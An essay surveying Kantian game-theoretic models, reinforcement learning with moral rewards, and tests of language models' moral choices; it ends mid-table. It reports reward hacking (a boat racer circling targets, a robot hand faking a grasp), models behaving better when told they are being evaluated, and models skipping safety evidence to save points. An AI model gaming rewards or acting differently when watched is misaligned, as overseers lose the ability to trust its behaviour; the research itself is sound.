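The best combination of actions for a team may require people to do different things. Suppose a fallen branch blocks a road that two neighbors share, and one person can clear it. If neither goes to clear it, both get 0. If one goes, that person gets 2 and the other gets 3. If both go, they get 2 each. A team would send one person, for a total of 5. Kantian players choose the best action for both to take, so both go and get 2 each. If they can randomize, each goes with a probability of 5/6 and expects about 2.08. The team does better, but only if it has some way to settle who goes.

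Sugden's team reasoners also need grounds for thinking that the others are reasoning as a team. They would not contribute to the joint project alongside someone they know will not.

Rule utilitarians, such as Harsanyi, follow the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. They count everyone's welfare, whereas *homo moralis* counts only what she would get. In a symmetric game the two agree, since everyone gets the same when everyone acts alike. In the car sale, a rule utilitarian can also point out that if sellers generally felt free to hide faults, buyers would pay for more inspections and trust even honest sellers less, though a single fraud might have neither effect.

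The lone contributor follows a rule even though doing so plainly does no good, which critics call rule worship. A rule utilitarian can adopt a better rule, such as "contribute unless you know that the others won't". If everyone followed this rule and trusted the others to do so, the project would still succeed, and nobody would waste a contribution on an unwilling partner. But with enough such exceptions, following rules becomes hard to distinguish from judging each case by its consequences.

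### Measuring Kantian concern

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) tried to measure k separately from people's concern about how payoffs are shared. At a laboratory in Tilburg, 136 participants made decisions in 18 games. In each game, one player moved first. Participants stated what they would do in both roles and what they expected others to do.

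Six of these were trust games. In some of them, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who could then share, leaving both with R points, or keep 90 and leave the first player 10. A first player might be sure that the second would not share. If she cares only about what each person actually ends up with, R should not affect her choice, because she expects nobody to receive it. If she is partly Kantian and would share in the second role, R does matter, because she would receive it if the other person played as she does. She might then trust him when R is 70 but not when it is 50.

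Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated k together with Fehr and Schmidt's measures of how much people dislike being behind others (α) and ahead of them (β). They focused on the 112 participants whose estimates were not extreme. The medians were 0.10 for k, 0.11 for α and 0.18 for β, though individual values of k ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. When they sorted participants into two or three types, every type had a k between 0.09 and 0.15, and no type was purely selfish. The estimate of k for the group as a whole rose from 0.10 to 0.20 when they assumed that people were averse to risk.

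A k of 0.10 is too small to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by itself, but it can change the choice of a person who also has the α of 0.16 and β of 0.24 found for the group as a whole. If the other player cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.24 × 4 = 2.74 by defecting, so cooperating is better. If her k were 0, defecting would be worth 3.04. Even with a k of 0.10, she cooperates only if she thinks the other player is at least 84% likely to do so.

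*Homo moralis* cannot explain everything that looks like moral motivation. Capraro and colleagues point out that if V counts only money, the formula cannot explain why wording changes people's choices.

### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

People may also universalize when they judge others. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told participants a story about 20 vacationers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. Two people could use it harmlessly, but if more than seven did, the fish would die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will use it.

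When none of the others wanted the hook, 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use it. When all of them wanted it but held back to protect the fish, only 44% found his using it acceptable, even though John's fishing was equally harmless in both versions.

In a second experiment, all the other vacationers were interested in John's method but kept to traditional ones out of personal commitment. John's action was acceptable to 51% of participants when widespread use of his method would destroy the fish, and to 93% when it would not. This makes it unlikely that participants were only following the other vacationers' example. It does not entirely rule out a concern about fairness, because in every case where fewer participants approved, John could fish safely only because others held back. In a separate group, 56% found unfairness a convincing reason why his action was wrong, while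 86% found the bad outcome if everyone did it a convincing reason.

Another version tested whose welfare people considered. John now ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it, though he would lose nothing himself. Approval of his using the oil still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen also wanted to use it. People were therefore considering everyone who used the lake, as a rule utilitarian would, and not only what John would get if others acted like him, as *homo moralis* does.

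Not everyone reasoned this way. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested people for each participant, 55% always accepted John's action, 18% never did, and only 27% changed their answers. They had excluded half of their 700 recruits for failing control questions. In a study of 191 children aged 4 to 11, more children accepted a boy taking a stone from a path for his collection when no other child wanted one. But most children who heard two such stories gave the same answer to both.

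Participants in the study by Awad and colleagues seemed to judge cutting in line in a similar way. It isn't obvious how people work out what would happen if everyone cut, because each person in line would be trying to anticipate the others. *How do People Universalize?* simulates lines in which everyone feels free to cut, and compares people's judgments with models that differ in how deeply they plan and anticipate others.

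### What counts as the same action

If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, yet it isn't wrong to be a dentist. Levine and colleagues answer that people universalize the freedom to do something, not the act itself. Everyone is already free to become a dentist, and this does no harm because few people want to. This leaves open how to describe the act. When John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule might be that everyone may use it, that everyone may use it on 17 July, or that everyone named John may use it.

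The description of an action also matters in games. Suppose two people are carrying a sofa, facing each other from opposite ends. If both walk forward, they push against each other, but if both walk toward the door, the sofa moves, with one of them walking backward. "Walk forward" and "walk toward the door" are the same action only for the person facing the door.

Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, shows that relabeling one player's options can change what the standard models predict. He proposes a definition of universalisation that does not depend on labels. When a player considers changing her action, she imagines the others changing theirs so that each gains or loses as much by their own aims as she does by hers. In symmetric games, this gives the same results as Roemer's theory and *homo moralis*. In other games, it seems to require comparing how much different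 people sacrifice, which is the difficulty Harsanyi's observer faced.

### People in unequal positions

When players' positions differ, they may disagree about which action they would most like everyone to take. *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer, 2010) instead defines a set of contributions as a Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer all contributions to be scaled up or down by the same factor. Such an outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing, at least when everyone contributes something and contributions either all help or all harm the other players.

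Choosing as if everyone would choose the same way may leave a poor person worse off than selfishness would. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies two people who divide their money between a shared fund and private spending. Each person's utility is the logarithm of the fund plus the logarithm of his own private spending, so he ranks outcomes by the fund multiplied by that spending. Suppose one person has 10 and the other has 15.

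| | Poor gives | Rich gives | Product for poor | Product for rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts selfishly | 1.67 | 6.67 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Both give the same share of income | 5 | 7.5 | 62.5 | 93.8 |
| Both keep the same amount | 3.75 | 8.75 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

If each person chooses as if both would change their contributions in proportion, each gives half his money. The poor person loses by this, so he has reason to refuse. In this model, he gains only if the rich person has less than 1.25 times as much money as he does. If each instead chooses as if both would change their private spending in proportion, many outcomes qualify, including the one in the last row. The rich person prefers equal shares of income and the poor person prefers equal spending, and both can claim to be treating everyone alike.

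One remedy is for the rich person to give the poor one some money first. If he hands over 1.5, they have 11.5 and 13.5. If each then gives half, the products are 71.9 and 84.4, and both do better than by acting selfishly.

Another option is to set minimum contributions and count only what people give beyond them. If the rich person must give 5 before his contributions count, the equal-spending outcome becomes a Kantian equilibrium in contributions, with each person giving 3.75 beyond the minimum. In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) prove that suitable minimums can make any efficient outcome in which everyone contributes a Kantian equilibrium. They see this as an advantage because it lets a society pursue its preferred idea of fairness without waste. It also means that Kantian reasoning alone does not determine how much each person should give.

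### People who take advantage

A Kantian who cooperates with a defector gets 0, and the defector gets 4. If people meet at random, a Kantian in this game always gets exactly 1 less on average than the defectors around her. Roemer accepts that people will reason in his way only if they trust each other.

She can protect herself better if the players move in turn. Suppose she plans to cooperate if she goes first and to copy the other player if she goes second. If everyone did this, each would get 3, so the plan passes the Kantian test just as unconditional cooperation does, but it also has her defect against anyone who opens by defecting. Van Leeuwen and Alger predict this pattern for a *homo moralis* with a k of 0.2 in four of their six sequential prisoner's dilemmas. She still risks cooperating with a defector when she goes first or when both players move at the same time.

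The Kantian acts much as if the other player would copy her with probability k, and some critics suspect that she must secretly believe her choice affects his. Salonia distinguishes her from such a magical thinker because she can be certain that the other player has already defected and still care about what would happen if both acted as she does. She is therefore not making a factual mistake, although a selfish player can still ask why an outcome that won't occur should matter.

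### Whether this is Kant's morality

Kant asked whether a person could will that everyone act on her principle, and he did not think the answer depended on her own gain. Roemer's players instead choose whatever would benefit them most if everyone did it. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) calls the connection to Kant's ideas "quite loose", notes that Roemer recognizes this, and suggests rule utilitarianism as another interpretation.

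In the car sale, the Kantian term was the same for concealing and disclosing because it was calculated on the assumption that buyers would go on paying 5,000. On a common reading of Kant, however, the seller's plan to conceal the fault fails his test because it works only while buyers trust sellers, and nobody would trust them if they all hid faults.

Suppose that if all sellers hid faults, nobody would trust them enough to buy their cars, and each would get 1,000 from the scrapyard. The average payoff over both roles would then be 500, compared with 1,750 if all sellers were honest. *Homo moralis* now discloses the fault if k is above 4/9, or about 0.44. This is closer to Kant's verdict, but a seller with a lower k still commits the fraud.

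A defender can reply that the theory can be useful even if it isn't Kant's. The more serious problem is who counts as "everyone". Sloev and Lianos include competition between firms among the dilemmas that Kantian reasoning can solve. Two rival firms would each most like both of them to produce less and charge more, so if they consider only each other, they solve their dilemma by behaving like a cartel, at their customers' expense.

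## Training a machine to combine a goal with moral limits

The seller in the car example has three options and knows what each will bring her. A robot may face millions of situations, so designers often let it learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. After each action, the robot receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. It gradually develops a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward measures only progress toward a goal, nothing in training discourages the robot from harming people along the way.

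Researchers usually add a separate training signal for moral conduct. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of the field, found that many systems reward ethical conduct alongside profit or efficiency, or penalize unethical actions. It advised researchers to stop demonstrating that this approach can work and focus on how to represent ethics in these signals.

### Limits learned from examples

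Parents may find it hard to write down which films are unsuitable for their children, but they can say yes or no to particular ones. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, including Rossi, built a recommendation program that learns from such answers (*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, 2018). During a teaching phase, someone tells the program whether each of its choices is allowed. It then makes real recommendations and learns from users' ratings, but nobody tells it anymore when it breaks a limit.

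The program estimates how much reward and how much approval each option would get, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks the option with the highest value of

σ × (expected reward) + (1 − σ) × (expected approval).

The designer sets σ between 0, where the program follows only the limits it has learned, and 1, where it follows only the ratings. Suppose a horror film has an expected reward of 0.9 and an expected approval of 0.1, while a comedy has 0.6 and 0.9. The program recommends the horror film if 0.3σ > 0.8(1 − σ), which is true when σ is above about 0.73.

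If the program knew exactly which films were allowed, every approval would be 0 or 1. Ratings differ by at most 1, so any σ below 0.5 would keep out every forbidden film. A weighted sum can therefore work like a strict rule if the reward from a violation is limited. The seller's profit had no limit, so a large enough profit could always tempt her.

To test the program, the researchers took 1,000 films and 100 users from a public collection of ratings. They gave the users random ages and made up rules about which genres suited which ages. The table shows the results for 50,000 recommendations after 100,000 teaching examples. Regret is how much less reward a recommendation earned, on average, than the best available choice.

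| Setting | Regret | Forbidden recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| σ = 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |
| Program that knows the rules | 0.229 | 0 |

Going from 0.75 to 1 produced eleven times as many forbidden recommendations and almost no gain. The program's apparent advantage at 0.25 over one that has the exact rules is probably noise. The program with the exact rules does not use the teaching examples, yet its regret still varied between 0.215 and 0.229 as the number of examples changed.

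These figures come from a version of the program that picked its teaching examples at random. At σ = 0.25, that version made no forbidden recommendations. A version that chose examples partly by whether it predicted the teacher would approve them made 542, presumably because its examples included too few of the films it was supposed to avoid.

Obeying limits sacrifices little reward if plenty of good films break none of them. Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which the program chose doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and earned reward for the correct dose. They gave some patients two invented traits and forbade the program to prescribe the drug to anyone with both. The program could now earn reward from these patients only by breaking the limit. With σ at 0.25, it broke the limit in about 75 of every 1,000 decisions. The rate among patients with both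 traits must have been higher, since the limit applied to no one else.

### Switching between two policies

In a game, one move affects what is possible later, so a program has to plan ahead. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, applied a similar idea to Pac-Man. The player earns points by eating dots and must avoid ghosts. After eating a special capsule, the player can eat the ghosts for 200 points each, but the researchers treated this as wrong.

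The program was not told to avoid eating ghosts. Instead, it was given 100 games played by a demonstrator, another program that incurred a heavy penalty for eating ghosts and made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. It then used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behavior to a reward that would explain it. The inferred reward made eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game, while the demonstrator's actual reward made it at most twice as bad. Different rewards can explain the same behavior, so examples may show clearly what to avoid without showing how much it matters.

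The researchers trained a limit-following policy on the inferred reward and a points policy on the game's points. The points policy averaged 1,676 points. The limit-following policy averaged 1,269 points, where the maximum without eating ghosts is 1,370, and it ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A third component, the orchestrator, selects which policy makes each move. Its setting λ runs in the opposite direction to σ. At λ = 0 the orchestrator always uses the points policy, and at λ = 1 it always uses the limit-following policy.

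Between these extremes the behavior changed abruptly, because a weight affects a choice only when it is large enough to reverse it. The program ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when λ was above 0.22. A designer who sets λ to 0.2 to give the limit some weight therefore gets a program that mostly ignores it. *Homo moralis* likewise switched from defecting to cooperating when k passed 1/3.

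At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the points policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, then the limit-following policy while any ghost could be eaten, and then the points policy again. This is a sensible way to combine the two policies, but the designers had made it easy to find. They gave the orchestrator only one fact about the game, the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man could eat, which is exactly what matters for this limit. In ordinary life, perhaps nobody will know in advance which facts matter.

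### Calculating a sufficient weight

A designer can also calculate the weight instead of trying values until the behavior changes. Rodriguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, published an algorithm for this. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, connected it with moral philosophy. They describe a moral value by norms, which require or forbid actions, together with ratings of how praiseworthy actions are, because some good actions go beyond duty. The combined reward is

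R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E).

R₀ is the reward for the program's own goal, R_N is −1 for each violation of a norm, and R_E is a positive reward for praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if it never violates a norm and collects as much R_E as possible. It is ethical-optimal if it also does at least as well at the goal as every other ethical policy. The method, ethical embedding, looks for the smallest weight w on the ethical rewards above which only ethical-optimal policies maximize the combined reward R.

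In their example, a robot on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit someone, or carry it to a bin. The robot gets a reward of 20 for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that. Later rewards count for less. Three policies are worth considering because each is best for some value of w.

| Policy | Goal | Morality | Best when w is |
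|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The algorithm takes the policy with the highest moral score and the runner-up, and finds the weight at which they are equally good:

0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, so w = 0.84/0.12 = 7.

With w set to 7.1, the robot learned to use the bin within 1,500 practice runs.

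Any larger weight would also work in theory, because ethical policies all have the same moral score and differ only in how well they achieve the goal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer the smallest weight that works because it changes the original task least. A very large weight could also slow learning, because enormous moral rewards and penalties would make small improvements at the robot's job hard to detect.

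The calculated weight is sufficient only for the situations the designer included. Similarly, a penalty that keeps the seller honest at one price may fail when a buyer would pay more. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the method to an agent that had to do a task without pushing people and could also rescue someone in danger. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always began in the same position, but ensuring ethical behavior from every possible starting position required a weight of 3.56.

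The guarantee also requires that at least one ethical policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set genuine moral dilemmas aside, partly because they hold that each option has good arguments for it, so a machine that chooses badly does no more harm than a person would. This excludes the seller who has promised her brother to keep quiet and has also promised the buyer a car, even though she needs guidance more than most people.

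Finally, the robot has to find the best policy. Simple learning methods do this reliably in small worlds with enough practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that a policy slightly short of the best will be almost ethical. Calculating the weight also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm first has to find every policy that is best for some weight. According to Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), the exact version for several agents works only on small problems, so they developed a version that uses deep learning.

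Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several values at once in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. Their example is a self-driving car that weighs safety, comfort and reaching its destination. The car learns to drive differently depending on how the designer ranks the three, and the method does not determine which ranking is right.

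### Keeping a limit every time

A weighted sum counts ten violations in one game and none in the next nine the same as one violation in each of ten games. That is fine for electricity use but not for killing, because good behavior in one game does not bring back anyone killed in another. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, therefore trained agents on a utility calculated separately for each game:

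u = g(v)·R − c·v.

Here R is the score, v is the number of violations, and c is a small penalty for each one. The factor g(v) is close to 1 while the violations stay within a budget and close to 0 once they exceed it, so a high score can no longer make up for exceeding the budget. With a budget of one violation and a penalty of 1, a game with a score of 34 is worth about 33 after one violation and about −2 after two.

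The researchers used Craftax, a survival game in which agents can easily get food by killing harmless animals but can also grow plants. Without any limit, agents killed an animal in 95% of games. The researchers compared the new method with a fixed weight and with an adaptive penalty, which rises when the average number of violations is above a target and falls when it is below. For a given average score, all the methods produced about the same average number of violations. They differed in how often an agent killed more than one animal in a single game.

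| Method | Average score | Games with more than one killing | Killings per game in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adaptive penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison probably works against the agent with the fixed weight, although Singh and colleagues say it favors that agent because its score is a little higher. The agent got its higher score partly by killing nearly twice as often on average, and this alone would produce more bad games. The agent with the adaptive penalty is a fairer comparison, and the agent with a budget for each game has a real but small advantage over it. The advantage was larger when the limit was on cutting down trees. The agent with a budget for each game exceeded that limit by more than one unit of wood in 10% of games, compared with 55% for the agent with the adaptive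 penalty.

Keeping to the budget in each playthrough lowered the score no more than keeping to it on average. But the results come from a single game, with three training runs per method, and even the best agent sometimes broke its limit. The budget also permits one killing per playthrough. When the researchers allowed none, all the methods scored about 16% lower.

### Moral rewards for language models

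A language model already has habits from its training text, so a designer who adds a moral reward is changing existing behavior. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place the available methods on a scale. It runs from fixed rules written by designers to values that a model acquires without anyone stating them, for example when people rank its answers and it learns to produce the kind they prefer. Tennant et al. favor the middle of the scale, where the designer states a moral principle as a reward and the agent learns how to act on it.

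*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, a 2025 conference paper, trained a small language model, the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Depending on the experiment, the model was rewarded with its own payoff, rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, or penalized for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned from training on its own payoffs.

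The two moral rewards encourage different behavior. In the dilemma used earlier, cooperating always adds 2 to the players' combined payoff, so a model rewarded for that total should cooperate even with a player who always defects. The penalty does not apply to defecting against such a player. It makes the model a more careful partner, but gives two models stuck in mutual defection no incentive to cooperate.

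Some of the strategies carried over to other two-player games, which is encouraging because it means the model had not simply memorized its moves in one game. But in the new games, the model still chose between two labeled moves with stated payoffs. A model that plays them well may still mislead a buyer in conversation, where nobody lists the moves and it has to recognize that withholding information would be a kind of defection.

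In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) trained a larger model, GPT-4o, on worked examples instead of rewards. Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated too much in economic games and responded little to changes in the payoffs. The examples showed what either a purely self-interested agent or *homo moralis*, each defined by a utility function, would choose. A small set was enough to shift the model's choices toward those of the agent it was copying.

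The tuned models were also tested on dilemmas about self-driving cars and on setting prices in competition with other firms. In the pricing case, acting like *homo moralis* may be worse for customers than acting selfishly, because rivals who cooperate only with each other form a cartel.

### When the signal and the conduct come apart

Programs often find ways to earn a reward without doing what the designer wanted, and this can happen with a moral reward too. Rossi and Mattei mention a boat-racing program that went in circles hitting the same targets instead of racing, and a robot hand that moved between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp the object.

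If the robot on its way to work could take garbage back out of the bin, it could spend all day moving the same garbage and never arrive. It gets a reward of 7.1 each time it puts the garbage in and loses 1 for each step, so, ignoring the discount for later rewards, it gains from any round trip of up to seven steps. The guarantee of ethical embedding would not prevent this, because the method defines an ethical policy as one that collects as much praise as possible. The robot would therefore count as perfectly ethical. The designer could reward it only once for each piece of garbage, but would have to foresee the problem.

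Penalties can fail in similar ways. To discourage unprovoked violence, Singh and colleagues penalized agents for killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away and treated closer killings as self-defense. As they acknowledge, this measures distance rather than threat. An agent breaks the rule by shooting back at a distant archer but not by walking up to a creature and killing it.

Learning the moral signal from examples avoids the need to write such a rule, but the signal is unreliable where examples are missing. Singh and colleagues also took pairs of games, labeled the better game in each pair, and fitted a utility function to them. In the games used for the rule about distant killings, no agent had broken the rule more than once. The fitted function correctly ranked games without a violation above games with one, but among high-scoring games it ranked three violations above one.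 Agents trained on it scored worse and behaved no better.

A designer needs examples of bad behavior to build a good moral signal. In a game, the designer can let agents misbehave and collect as many examples as necessary. A hospital cannot give patients the wrong drug to collect examples, so it would need simulations, past records or written rules for the worst cases.

### Whether to keep the moral part separate

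Noothigattu and colleagues considered merging the goal and the limit earlier, by adding the two rewards or by mixing two sets of example games. They kept two policies so that an observer could see which one was making each move. If the program eats a ghost, the observer can tell whether the orchestrator selected the wrong policy or the limit-following policy failed. A designer can also change the balance by retraining only the orchestrator. Keeping the policies separate is useful, but knowing which policy made a move does not explain why the policy produced it.

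Separate parts can also use different techniques. Rossi and Loreggia compare this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They suggest that machine learning could handle preferences while explicit logical rules handle ethics and monitor the result. People could then still read and correct a rule against deceiving buyers.

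But combining safe parts does not always produce a safe system. A car sales program might promise a buyer delivery today while following a profit policy, then switch to a policy that respects moral limits. If the car turns out to be unsafe, the program must either break the promise or deliver a dangerous car, although the second policy would never have led it to make the promise. Rossi and Mattei call for ways to derive a system's ethical properties from those of its parts, and consider it risky to combine many such systems without such methods.

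A merged objective lets the agent plan for its goal and its limits together. The 2025 study of the rescuing agent compared an agent that learned from merged rewards with one that followed explicit reasons and gave one obligation strict priority over another. The merged agent learned that it could continue its task for a while and still arrive in time for the rescue. Strict priority ruled out this delay, even though it harmed nobody. However, someone who sees an agent continue its task while a person is in danger cannot easily tell whether it has calculated correctly or gives the rescue too little weight.

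Tennant and colleagues report another argument for merging, from the philosopher Peter Railton. A moral component added to a finished system can be easy to remove without making the system less capable. Ethics that an agent learns from the start, along with everything else, should be harder to remove. They add that moral training may not achieve this in language models, because some evidence suggests that fine-tuning only puts a wrapper around an otherwise unchanged model. Such a model would have the drawbacks of both designs, since nobody could read its moral limits and anyone able to retrain it could remove them.

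How serious this is depends on who controls the system. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check each proposed action against written rules, and its customers cannot switch the check off unless the company publishes the model for anyone to download. In the January 2026 talk *Between Rules and Reasoning*, Tennant again argued for combining formal rules with learning, so that language-model agents adopt moral goals as well as obey rules. For example, a program that replaces the car seller could learn from experience how to deal fairly with buyers, while a separate check blocks any sale in which the program has not disclosed a known fault. The check would still miss a fault that the program had learned not to look for.

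## Testing whether the resulting choices are moral

One good choice is not enough to judge a decision procedure, in a person or a machine, because different motives can lead to the same choice. A seller may tell a buyer about a fault in the product because she is honest, because she is afraid of getting caught, because it is the habit of her trade, or because she likes to think of herself as a decent person. A tester has to vary the circumstances and see which changes affect the choice.

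### Raising the price

The simplest change is to make the right option require a greater sacrifice from the agent. She passes if she keeps choosing it, or gives it up only when the sacrifice is so large that most people would excuse her. She fails if a trivial sacrifice changes her mind.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested nine language models in a farming game. Each model drove two tractors that fetched corn across a pasture with 18 animals in it. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it with no fuel penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel. Rocks and hay bales served as controls. Driving over a rock used 10 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so the models took fuel penalties into account. Driving over a hay bale had no penalty, so the bales showed whether a model avoided animals in particular or obstacles in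 general.

The models were told that their score depended on crops, teamwork and morality, but were not given a definition of morality. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met and 70% of the bales, while GPT-4o mini drove over about 99% of both. GPT-5.6 Sol drove over 0.9% of the animals but also only 1% of the bales, so its low figure for animals is weaker evidence of concern for them than Terra's.

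The researchers then varied the penalty for going around an animal from 1 to 8 units. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when the penalty was 1 unit and 38.7% when it was 8. Terra's rate rose by about 4 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed.

An agent with one fixed moral weight would go around the animals until the detour took more than a certain amount of fuel, and then always drive over them. Sonnet drove over them gradually more often as the detour took more fuel. That looks more like a group of agents with different weights, which makes some sense because a fresh copy of the model made each decision. Some models drove over animals even when going around took no extra fuel, which no positive weight on the animals can explain. A model that spares the animals at every fuel level up to 8 units may be following a constraint against driving over them, or may value them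 at more than 8 units of fuel.

### Letting the agent avoid finding out

Someone can respond well to every harm she knows about and still avoid learning about other harms. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested for this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). A subject chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. In one version, another person got $1 from A and $5 from B. In the other version, these amounts were reversed, so A was better for both people.

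*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* reports that 74% of subjects who knew they were in the first version chose B. Another group did not know which version they were in, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44% of this group chose without clicking.

A person who would give up $1 so that a stranger gains $4 has a good reason to click and find out which version she is in. If she doesn't click and the versions are equally likely, both options give the recipient $3 on average, so taking the $6 looks blameless. The "moral wiggle room" in the paper's title refers to this kind of excuse.

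The result has replicated well. Grossman and Hua collected 14 published studies in which between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided the information and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when they received it automatically. The drop in altruism is smaller than the share who avoided the information, presumably because many of them would have been selfish anyway.

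But people who don't click aren't always looking for an excuse. Some are just inattentive, and a few studies, including one in Norway, found no effect. Grossman found in 2014 that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when the screen revealed the payoffs by default. A tester should therefore also offer information that cannot create an obligation. People readily click in that case, which suggests that many who don't click in the original game are avoiding the obligation. An agent passes if she looks as readily in the original game as she does when no obligation can follow.

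*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. Four models decided whether to launch a system, for instance in healthcare, and could first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancelled one earned nothing. In 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when there was no point deduction for doing so and it created no duties. A deduction of 60 points cut the rate to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 18% for OpenAI's o3. A duty to fix any problem they found had a much smaller effect. With that duty and no deduction, o3 still inspected the evidence 86% of the time, though the rate fell to 40% if the duty came with possible delay or cancellation. The models mostly avoided inspecting because of the lost points, whereas many people in the dictator game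 seem to avoid information because of the obligation it creates.

Skipping an inspection that uses many points can be reasonable. If every undiscovered problem leads to a failure, inspecting saves an average of 150 points times the chance of a problem, which is 15 points when the chance is 10% and 105 when it is 70%. A model that only maximized points should therefore respond strongly to the chance. In the main experiment, raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. Raising the severity of the possible problem from negligible to high increased o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%, although the points at stake were the same. This could be a response to the harm itself, unless the models treated a negligible problem as one that would not cause a failure.

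### Adding options to the menu

If a person gives because she cares about the recipient, her giving should not depend on options that leave the recipient's situation unchanged. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested more than the one-dollar version of taking described earlier. In another version, dictators could take up to $5, and in the last, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

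| Dictators could | Number of dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The recipients needed money no less in the second and third versions than in the first, yet most of the giving disappeared, perhaps because keeping everything was no longer the worst thing a dictator could do. In *Dictator game giving*, Bardsley (2008) also found that letting people take a partner's money could reverse their generosity. He leaned towards the view that such giving is an artefact of the experiment, because subjects pick up cues about what the experimenter expects.

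Erna's refusal of the last apple showed that menu dependence is not always a failure. It is a failure only if the new option changes nothing that should matter. That appears to be the case here, so most of the dictators seem to fail as altruists.

The last row is more favorable to them. When both players had earned their money, 66% of the dictators neither gave nor took, although each could have taken $5. They behaved like people with a constraint against taking others' earnings and no particular wish to be generous. A tester could similarly give the car seller the option of hiding a second, more dangerous fault. If she now hides the first fault because it seems minor by comparison, she had probably been disclosing it to avoid being the worst kind of seller.

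### Taking away the audience

An agent who wants only to look good should behave worse when nobody can see her. Experimenters can approximate this condition with a double-blind procedure, in which even they cannot connect a choice with the person who made it. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the hidden-payoff game under this procedure and confirmed the original findings. Subjects who stayed ignorant can't have done so just to impress the experimenter. They may have wanted to keep a good opinion of themselves, and no experiment can hide their choices from them.

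People who test machines usually vary what they tell them. Brazilek and colleagues normally left animals out of the instructions. In further runs, two models were told either that the shift was an evaluation or that their score would include how they treated animals. The table shows the share of animals the models drove over.

| Model | Usual instructions | Told it is an evaluation | Told animals count |
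|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
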